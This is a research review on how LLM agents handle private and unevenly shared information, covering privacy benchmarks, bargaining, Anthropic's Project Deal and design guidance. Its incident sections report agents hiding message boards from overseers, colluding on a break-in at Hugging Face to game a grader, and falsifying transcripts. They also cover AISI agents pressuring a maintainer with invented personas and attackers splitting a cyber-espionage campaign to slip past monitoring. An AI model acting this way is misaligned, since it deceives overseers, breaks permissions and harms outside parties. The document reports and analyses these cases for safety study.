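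With the protection, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The final price divided by the budget also rose, from 0.890 to 0.908. Rani reports this as a slight improvement in the outcome, but for a buyer it is a slightly worse deal. With a budget of $3,000, Alice would pay about $54 more.

The guarantee also doesn't fully apply to the version that Rani tested. Cutting high offers down to the budget makes offers cluster at exactly $3,000, which a careful insurer would notice. The proof instead assumes a publicly known ceiling, which Rani leaves for future work. A negotiation that reaches the last round also reveals the budget exactly, because by then the random amount is zero and the formula's offer equals the budget.

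The negotiators in these tests were formulas, and the observer watched without taking part. A real insurer could test the other side, for example by refusing a reasonable offer to see how it responds. Operators could still apply the basic idea to LLM agents by having a program choose the figures and the model write the messages that present them.

### Tracking where each fact goes

Random offers protect a number, but most secrets are facts that an agent may properly tell one person and not another. The agent therefore needs to track where each fact came from and who is about to receive it. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this for a personal assistant with access to mail, a calendar and notes.

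In a pilot study, an assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw leaked private information in 87 of 240 tasks, and it completed the task in 67 of those 87. In one case, it had to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee and told that employee that there had been a covert investigation, although nothing in the result the user asked for would have looked wrong.

PrivacyFlow makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent rates how sensitive the data is, then traces where each planned disclosure comes from and what it is for. It considers what the recipient already knows and simulates what they could infer from the new message. Finally, it carries out a pared-down version of the plan, blocks the plan, or asks the user.

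The simulation step addresses leaks that filters miss, in which the recipient works out private information by combining a message with what he already knows. If Omar knows about the clinic near Maya's office, telling him only that she is "busy every Tuesday morning" may reveal as much as the word "hospital" would. A stranger would learn much less from it.

Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Without the PrivacyFlow method, agents got through 68% to 90% of individual tasks without a privacy failure, but only 13% to 53% of whole sequences. Most of this gap arises because the risk accumulates across tasks. An agent that is safe 90% of the time on each task will get through six independent tasks without a leak only about half the time. PrivacyFlow raised the share of completed sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. Simply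 instructing the agents to protect privacy changed the pass rate on individual tasks by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes lowered it.

These are the largest improvements from any remedy in this area, but the test involved one user's agent dealing with other people, and nobody has repeated it with agents on both sides. Another limitation is that language models judged the violations. Part of the improvement can also come from the agent asking the user, which hands back some of the work the user delegated.

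A stricter alternative is to attach labels to data and have ordinary software enforce them. Staab's team cites FIDES, a 2025 system that labels information by confidentiality and controls where it may flow. This has a clear advantage over a model that reasons about each case, because persuasion can't change a rule that software enforces. But someone has to decide in advance who may see what, and strict labels block too much. If Maya's hospital appointment is labeled "Maya only" and everything derived from it inherits the label, her assistant can't say "not Tuesday". The operator has to write an exception that allows a bare yes or no, and that brings back the problem from the six Tuesdays example.

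### Agents that inspect and forget

Agents also have an advantage over people in keeping secrets, because an operator can erase what an agent has read. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay.

Suppose a vendor wants $5,000 for a report on fraud among suppliers. The report would save a manufacturer $10,000 if it covers the manufacturer's supplier, and nothing otherwise. The manufacturer thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, and doesn't want to reveal which supplier it uses. The manufacturer would pay at most $2,000 for the unread report, so there is no sale. But suppose the manufacturer can send an agent that reads the report in a sealed environment, answers only "buy" or "don't buy", and is then deleted. If the report covers the supplier,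 the manufacturer buys it and comes out $5,000 ahead. If not, the manufacturer pays nothing and learns only that the report wasn't relevant.

Nasim Rahaman, Martin Weiss and colleagues built a simulated information marketplace for their 2024 paper *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. Agents in it buy information to answer questions for their principals, and can inspect the information before deciding whether to buy. They gave better answers when they could inspect it first, and also when they had larger budgets. But the models had biases that made them buy irrationally, so an agent that can see what it is buying may still choose badly.

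*NDAI Agreements*, a 2025 paper by Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues, models an inventor who must explain an idea to an investor who could steal it. Both sides delegate to agents inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs in it. If the hardware is secure enough for the value at stake, the inventor can disclose everything. If the idea is worth more than the hardware can protect, disclosing part of it is still better than disclosing nothing. Agents make mistakes, but the paper shows that capping what they may spend preserves most of the gains. These results are theoretical and depend on the hardware being as secure as the model assumes.

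The answer that leaves the sealed environment also discloses information. A single "buy" or "don't buy" carries at most one bit, but ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and an agent that may explain its decision could give away the whole report. Deleting the agent does not protect the report if a copy remains in a log or a shared memory, where AgentLeak found many leaks. A dishonest vendor could also manipulate the buyer's agent by hiding an instruction to buy in the report. The models in Liu's benchmark obeyed instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them.

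A mediator that sees both sides' limits, as in the bargaining experiments, could work the same way. Erasing the mediator afterwards would at least prevent it from carrying information from one negotiation into the next.

### What the benchmarks miss

Every benchmark needs a list of secrets, but real users don't supply one. Maya may be happy for her friend Omar to know about the hospital but not her manager, and she may change her mind after the diagnosis. Staab and colleagues come closest to capturing this by listing who may know each fact, but their list describes the wishes of an invented person and was designed to be consistent. How well agents guess real people's wishes is a separate question. Employees in Anthropic's book-trading experiment found that their agents were poor at guessing even their tastes in books.

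Leak rates also count all secrets equally, so revealing a client's addiction counts the same as revealing the client's preferred meeting time. Except in Liu's benchmark, which puts a price on disclosing a limit, the scores are a poor measure of the damage leaks do. An agent with a lower leak rate could still be more dangerous if it leaks more sensitive facts.

The tests are also short. Juneja and colleagues stop after ten rounds and Zou and colleagues after five meetings, while a real assistant may deal with the same colleagues for years. It may tell one colleague that its user can't meet on Tuesday and another that the user needs a taxi to the clinic. Neither fact reveals much alone, but if the two colleagues talk to each other, they could infer that the user has a medical appointment. Current scores mostly measure what one observer learns in one game, so they miss leaks that build up across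 many conversations, which may be the hardest kind for a user to notice.

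## Field trials, system logs and incidents

In December 2025 Anthropic had agents trade things that its employees owned, and the employees handed over the traded items afterwards. By contrast, researchers invented the users in the privacy benchmarks and most of the values in the bargaining experiments.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 volunteers in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The researchers turned the answers into the agent's instructions, so each agent initially knew only its own user's limits and preferences and had to learn everyone else's by talking. Each participant had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent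 had bought and sold.

The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting their users. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants weren't told which market was real until after they were surveyed about the results of all four.

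In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had learned enough from the interview to find something he liked, but evidently didn't know that he already owned one.

Users with the weaker model got worse deals. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

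| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20, so either price difference is roughly an eighth of the price. Some gaps were much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent opened by saying it could spend up to $100 on a bike. Every participant had the same $100, so this revealed less than it seems, and the seller's agent asked for only $75. The scripted counterparty in Liu's benchmark would have demanded the full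 $100.

Participants hardly seemed to notice which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides and 1 and 7 were each unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

The survey was too small to prove that nobody noticed the disadvantage. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Complaints could also be missing from the fairness ratings if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, because the rating for a Haiku agent that overpaid would then cancel out the rating for one that undercharged. Still, any awareness of the disadvantage was evidently slight.

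In the bargaining experiments, the information asymmetry is between the two agents. Project Deal also had one between users and their own agents, because users could not tell that they were poorly represented. The bike's owner could see the price of $38 but in an ordinary market would never learn about the $65. Survey participants saw all four sets of results, which users normally would not, and many still ranked the weaker model's results first. Akerlof's argument about used cars may apply to agents, since customers who can't tell a good agent from a poor one have little reason to pay extra for the good one.

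Instructions to bargain hard didn't make up for a weak model either. Users who gave their agents such instructions did not sell significantly more items, and they didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. They may have cared more about getting rid of things than about a few dollars. They were also colleagues trading cheap items, and one had told Claude that he did not want to seem like a haggler. All the agents ran on one company's models. If strangers were trading with more money at stake, the gap between good and poor agents could grow, though users might also watch their agents more closely.

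### Logs of failed runs

Project Deal measured how well the agents did for their users. Researchers also read logs of what agents said and did to find where they go wrong along the way. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 logs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks running models from 2024 and 2025. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, and withholding information 0.85%.

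The 0.85% figure for withholding looks surprisingly low given the hidden-profile experiments. But the agents in these frameworks share an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, so an agent seldom has anything important that the others lack. Withholding is also harder to see in a log than a bad answer to a question, because the reader has to know that some agent had the missing fact.

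Chen and colleagues applied the same list of failures to conversations that included HiddenBench tasks, and a language model found withheld information in about 18.5% of the conversations. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.85%, which is a share of failures, but dividing the facts among the agents probably accounts for much of the gap.

Separating the agents also changes which failures can occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes several that have no counterpart in the older list, so an operator who checks only for the older failures could miss them. For example, an agent may never discover what a potential partner can do, or may confidently report that something is missing when it isn't. Two parties may also end up with contradictory records.

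Pitre and colleagues also found that poor information sharing was rare in failed debates between agents, occurring in only 29 of 3,211. These agents, too, mostly worked from the same question. They failed to correct errors in 94.9% of the failed debates and had trouble reaching a sound consensus in 83.4%. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. But agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones.

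New evidence helped these groups more than additional agents did. Letting agents look things up cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven made no significant difference overall, and the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Ao and colleagues' proof would suggest this result, since agents who bring no evidence can't improve the best result a group can achieve.

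All these logs come from benchmark-style tasks, most of them short, so they can't show how often customers' systems fail or what happens to information that agents pass to one another over months.

### The AI Village

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a much longer-running group started by the research initiative AI Digest. It began with four agents working two hours a day. A little over a year later it had 27, working eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents.

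The agents lose information even when nobody withholds it. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to save in its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. A note that began as "probably fixed, but I couldn't test it" can end up as "fixed". The later agent then lacks something its earlier self knew, and can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. The agents wrote histories and handover notes to guard against this, but seldom read them.

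Access to the evidence did not always settle a dispute. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die to find out whether it was that day's saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the public chat that it was the saboteur, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records, and the agent that first noticed the confession had apologised for spreading unverified information. Unlike a group with a hidden profile, which lacks the decisive fact, these agents had the fact but stopped trusting it.

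False claims could also become more exaggerated as agents passed them on. The agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's staff were using it to check more than 100 million people. Each agent could have checked the claim against the original email, but reusing the summary was easier.

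Kozobarich observed the Village from outside and reports striking episodes without counting how often they occur. The mix of models and goals also kept changing, so it's unclear whether a given failure came from the memory system, the models or the odd assignments. Human staff could read the Village's group chat, but in the 2026 incidents, agents communicated where the people in charge weren't looking.

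### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own task, and the company intended the agents to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, during training, agents began leaving one another messages in an internal software service. In July they used a similar improvised message board to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

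Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents shared what they found and divided up the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point done work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others.

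The agents carried out the attack because they had read a public paper about the evaluation and wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores, and most of them already had the answer they needed. The agents could not correct the error by sharing information, because none of them knew how the real grader worked.

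Some people at OpenAI knew about parts of this weeks before the attack. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents gaining forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced it to agents using the board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know the board existed. By 8 July, agents had set up a new one.

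OpenAI's staff were therefore in much the same position as the agents in a hidden-profile experiment. One team had the decisive fact, but the people who decided whether to resume testing did not know it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

### What remains disputed about it

It is unclear how much the agents influenced one another to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly joined it. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams taught them to seek out and defer to other agents. One agent, for instance, stopped because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

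Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) is more cautious about how strongly the behaviour spread. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been especially easy to persuade. To separate persuasion from selection, researchers would have to show the board to randomly chosen agents.

Some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, according to OpenAI's account. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose account was published the same day, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the others. OpenAI says that its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, while Anderson says that the company disabled monitoring on purpose.

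The terms of the outside investigation are also disputed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body to have the same access as US transport-accident investigators.

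The records also have weaknesses. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of whether they could fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues, a team of three, had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had run about 5% of the agents involved, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

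### Messages left during a British test

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

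In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Unusual network traffic, rather than the public messages, alerted AISI.

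Anderson describes both this case and OpenAI's as agents colluding in a setting meant to keep them independent. The messages fit that description, but AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, so coordination seems to have played a smaller part here than at OpenAI.

AISI has not determined whether the agents believed that the people they approached were part of the exercise, and says its evidence so far is mixed. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly led agents to think there was no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs that gave them what they needed to succeed.

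### An attack in harmless-looking parts

In the third case, people divided the information on purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* summarises Anthropic's findings that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, that it targeted about 30 organisations, and that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. The attackers pretended the work was defensive testing for a security firm.

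The attackers also split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents, along with false explanations of their purpose. Only the attackers had the whole plan. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed for the same reason as the agents' own judgement. Combining the tasks would have revealed what the campaign was for, as in a hidden profile, but here the attackers wanted nobody to combine them.

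An agent that sees only the information its task requires can't leak anything else, which protects privacy, but it may also be unable to tell what the task is for.

Unlike in the other two cases, the agents hid nothing from the people directing them. The uninformed party was Anthropic, whose model they were using. The facts come from Anthropic's own investigation, and a law firm's summary adds no evidence for them.

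### How the incidents compare with the experiments

Groups on HiddenBench often failed to share four facts, while the agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages. This may be due less to ability than to what the agents knew about their situation. An agent with an impossible task knows it is stuck and has a reason to ask for help, whereas a HiddenBench agent has no sign that the others lack its fact. Messages on a board also remain available to agents that arrive later. Nobody has checked what OpenAI's agents failed to share, so there is no full-information baseline for comparison.

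In Huang's laboratory experiment on secret communication, agents never managed to convey a number past another agent that blocked suspicious messages. That result now looks less reassuring, because the agents at OpenAI were writing in a place that nobody routinely checked and had no such agent to get past.

The agent that dropped its objection when another wrote "GO" deferred much like agents in Mansuri's experiments that went along with a majority even when their private answers differed. As in Anthropic's codebase conflict, agents at OpenAI also interfered with one another's work, but a shared aim and rules about when to hold off seem to have limited the damage.

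None of the incidents gives a usable rate. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the ten problem runs at AISI, or 21% of its 43 runs, but those nine were not independent because some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. At OpenAI, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that started the evaluation used the board, but most of them could do so only because one agent had set it up. If that agent had failed, the count might have been close to zero.

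The rates would also depend on the conditions. Both tests ran with some safeguards switched off, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That test measured break-ins, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents would start to cooperate when they encounter each other's notes.

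It is also unclear from the known cases how many others went unnoticed. OpenAI rebuilt its software service because heavy traffic had brought it down, and a group of agents that generated less traffic might have kept its message board for longer. AISI is now reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

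## Guidance on design and monitoring

Governments and research institutes have begun to publish advice on running several agents together. Most of it is expert judgement, though experiments support some of the recommendations. The documents report no test of their advice as a whole, such as comparing companies that followed it with companies that did not. Operators still have to decide which information each agent sees, so having this advice is better than having none.

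### Who can enforce a rule

Reid and colleagues' framework, written for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents and accept shared rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet and no rules apply to all of them.

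| Control | One organisation | Shared rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can see and do | All agents | Own agents | Own agents |
| Agreed meanings for messages | The organisation sets them | The rules set them | Only among volunteers |
| Records of what happened | One complete log | Signed logs that members can join up | Own side only |
| Testing the whole system | Yes | Joint tests | Only against simulated counterparties |
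| Undoing a mistaken deal | Usually possible | Cooling-off periods and arbitration | Goodwill or the courts |
| Watching for collusion | The organisation can | The marketplace can | Nobody has the full view |

Without shared rules, an organisation can apply controls only to its own agents. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every counterparty in an open environment as possibly hostile. It can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, as with a chatbot that helps customers choose from a catalogue. Alternatively, it can join voluntary schemes that let agents prove whom they work for. This keeps the agent more useful, but the schemes are immature and no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A reputation score based on endorsements would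 be unreliable there, because one owner could supply thousands of them.

An organisation can also misjudge which of these situations it is in. Reid and colleagues say this depends on the organisation's own deployment decisions, but they also warn that a service built for human customers changes once a customer sends an agent instead. That can happen without the organisation deciding anything, so it should test a customer-service agent against other agents even if it expects to serve only people.

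### Two earlier frameworks

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) covers only agents under one organisation. Two of its six types of failure directly concern information. Agents can misunderstand one another, or misjudge one another's knowledge, goals or future actions. In an invented example of misunderstanding, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A public announcements agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout, although neither agent withheld anything.

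The 2025 report focuses more on incompetent agents than deceptive ones, and says that no spectacular failure had yet occurred in deployment. A year later, agents at OpenAI organised the break-in at Hugging Face and coordinated fairly well. The report's advice on testing remains more relevant. It recommends starting in simulation, then moving to an isolated test environment, a limited pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. It also suggests multiplying any failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor. For example, if 2% of simulated jobs leak a secret, an operator using a factor of five should plan for 10%. The factor is a guess, but choosing one requires the operator to state how much it trusts the simulation. Pilot results can also be misleading, because people usually supervise pilots more closely than the finished system.

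Hammond and colleagues trace information asymmetries to limits on communication and to strategic behaviour, including hard bargaining and deception. They expect that as AI systems improve, incentives to keep secrets will matter more than limits on communication. If they are right, better models may prevent the misunderstanding about the substation but will not make a seller reveal its costs.

Their proposals are mainly for researchers. One is information design, the study of what to reveal to agents to influence what they do. Most of its results concern one informed party and one listener, and even simple cases with more parties can be too hard to compute. An operator with five agents will therefore have to rely on judgement and testing.

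Other official guidance from 2026 includes Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Reid and colleagues recommend both for the risks of single agents, which operators of multi-agent systems must also manage.

### Which facts, and in how much detail

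The operator first decides which facts each agent gets. The 2026 framework recommends giving agents only the information they may pass on. AgentLeak's results support a rule like this, because so many of the leaks were in messages between agents. Taken literally, though, the rule would keep a buyer's agent from knowing its user's reservation price, which it needs but must not reveal. A better rule is to give each agent the information it needs for its own decisions and to restrict separately what it may send.

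Reid and colleagues suggest placeholders for facts that an agent only needs to forward. For example, the agent writes "customer address" in a delivery order, and separate software checks that the recipient is allowed to have the address before filling it in. A placeholder doesn't work for a price limit, because the agent has to reason about the number.

The hidden-profile experiments support sharing everything, but how much to share depends on whom disclosure could hurt. If all the agents work for one principal and the facts aren't confidential, the operator should share them and accept longer contexts. If the facts belong to rivals or concern someone's private life, the operator should start by giving each agent only what it needs. Even then, some agent or person should see enough of the job to recognise its purpose, because the attackers in the espionage case Anthropic reported succeeded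 by giving each agent a harmless-looking part.

The next choice is how much detail agents reveal. Exact values hurt in some of Erdogan's markets and helped in others, so an operator should try both rankings and exact values on its own kind of deal. An agent can also prove a claim such as "sufficient funds" without showing the bank balance. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks similarly improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

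Several small proofs can add up to a full disclosure. If a supplier can request proof that a buyer is able to pay $40,000, then $45,000, then $47,500, it will soon have a good estimate of the buyer's budget. The operator could allow only one proof per deal, at the price the two sides have agreed.

### Whether to tell agents that others know different things

Telling agents that their information differs helped on HiddenBench, so the operator should do this when agents share a goal. Telling them which agent has what information also helps, because an agent with a question about delivery dates can then send it to the right one.

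An agent can know that another agent has different information without knowing what that agent will do with it. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues gives the example of a shop whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old game consoles. The purchasing agent orders huge quantities on the assumption that prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises them by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. To find such wrong assumptions before deployment, the report suggests having each agent predict what the others will do next and comparing the predictions with what they actually do. This requires an extra model call per agent at each step, so it suits testing better than everyday use.

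The operator should be more careful about what it tells agents that represent rivals. Telling a seller's agent that the buyer has a private deadline reveals that a deadline exists, even if the date stays private. It is safer to say only that each side has private limits, which most bargaining agents will assume anyway.

### Free talk, fixed forms or a mediator

The 2026 framework strongly favours structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. In its example, an employee asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form would have had empty fields for airport and cabin class, prompting the booking agent to ask.

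Experiments partly support this advice. In Wang's planning problems, agents passed on numbers more reliably than descriptions, and a scheduling program without a field for reasons can't reveal a hospital appointment. But a form has fields only for what its designer expected to matter. In the evacuation task, a form for choosing a destination might have had no place for the news about the dam. For agents with a shared goal, a sensible compromise is to add one open field for anything that might change the decision. Where privacy matters, software can check what an agent writes there before sending it.

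Both sides also have to interpret a form the same way. Reid and colleagues describe an order for 18 units of coffee with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent interprets the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Somebody therefore has to define the units and the date format when forms pass between organisations.

If the agents need to discuss, the exchange-then-decide procedure tested on HiddenBench is a good default. The framework's remedies for false consensus need more care. One is to have agents answer before they see each other's answers, but in a hidden profile nearly all of them start out wrong, so they need to exchange facts before they vote. Another is to add a devil's advocate, which helped GPT-4.1 but badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third is to shorten the discussion history, which could delete the one message that mattered.

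A mediator that knew the bargainers' exact values did well in Erdogan's experiments, but it suits only bargainers that trust it and report their values honestly. An intruder who breached the mediator could also find everyone's private information in one place.

### How to check claims

Asking a second agent to confirm a claim is easy, but agents often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and co-authors, in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The framework recommends mixing models from different developers, which should help somewhat.

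In the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents from more than one company spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake quickly. The general remedy is to check important claims against the original record rather than another agent's account of it.

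Direct checks cost money, and the agents that did best as receivers in MixTalk spent relatively little on them. An operator should therefore reserve checks for claims that would change the decision. For claims that nobody can check, Hammond and colleagues mention peer prediction, which scores each report against other people's reports in a way that rewards honesty. But it assumes that agents care about their scores, which is doubtful for LLM agents.

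### What to record and when to ask a person

The 2026 framework recommends recording each agent's actions, messages, intermediate results and interpretations of what it received. In the coffee example, both companies' message logs would show the same order, and only a record of the interpretations would reveal the confusion between bags and crates. When several organisations take part, each can sign its records so that it can't later deny having made them, although a signature doesn't prove that a record is true.

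Detailed logs are little use if nobody can follow them. Reid and colleagues suggested in 2025 that operators plant an error in a test run and time how long a manager takes to trace it. They also advised operators to focus more on controlling agents' actions than their reasoning. For example, an agent might need human approval to transfer money.

A poorly designed approval rule is easy to get around. In one of the 2025 report's invented cases, orders above $10,000 need approval, so an agent splits them into purchases of $9,999. A limit on total weekly spending would prevent that. The 2026 framework describes a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure partway through the negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Software should check the limit again just before committing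 to a deal, and a marketplace can add a cooling-off period.

Asking a person to approve every request doesn't work. If agents send 300 requests a day and each takes three minutes to review carefully, the reviews take 15 hours. A single reviewer with seven hours available will leave more than half the requests waiting or stop reading them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend using automatic rules for small, reversible actions, capping each reviewer's workload, and occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Human approval is most useful for large payments, commitments that are hard to undo, and disclosures of a kind the user hasn't already allowed. Even in these cases, a seller may withdraw an offer while the agent waits for an answer.

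### An illustration: buying ovens

In a hypothetical case, a bakery needs ten ovens by 1 March and would pay at most $50,000, including delivery. The bakery has a buying agent and a logistics agent, and each of three suppliers has its own agent.

| Fact | Buying agent | Suppliers' agents | Logistics agent | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of oven, quantity and delivery date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody can quote without them |
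| The bakery's $50,000 limit | Yes | No | No | The buying agent needs it to judge offers, and a supplier could use it to charge more |
| Reason for the date: a shop opening | No | No | No | The date is enough, and the reason shows that the bakery can't wait |
| Each supplier's cost | No | Own only | No | It is the supplier's secret |
| The three quotes | All | Own only | No | Suppliers that saw each other's quotes could match them |
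| Where and when to collect the ovens | Yes | Own only | Yes | Transport costs depend on it |
| Transport cost from each supplier | Yes | No | Yes | It can change which offer is cheapest |
| Shop manager's phone number | Placeholder | No | Placeholder | Software adds it to the delivery order |

The logistics agent's information turns out to be decisive.

| Supplier | Supplier's cost | Quote | Transport | Total price to the bakery |
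|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $38,000 | $43,000 | $2,000 | $45,000 |
| B | $36,000 | $40,000 | $9,000 | $49,000 |
| C | $42,000 | $45,000 | $1,000 | $46,000 |

Supplier B has the lowest quote but is the most expensive after delivery, because heavy lorries can't reach its warehouse. The bakery's form has no field for road restrictions, so the logistics agent reports the problem in the open field. The bakery has also told its two agents that each has facts the other lacks, which gives the buying agent a reason to wait for the transport costs before choosing.

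The suppliers' agents may write anything, but an offer counts only if it is on a form that states the currency, what the price includes, and the date with the month in words. Before paying, the bakery asks A for the serial numbers of the ovens A has set aside and checks them with the manufacturer. Software blocks any order that would cost more than $50,000 including delivery. A manager approves the final order, because it would be hard to reverse.

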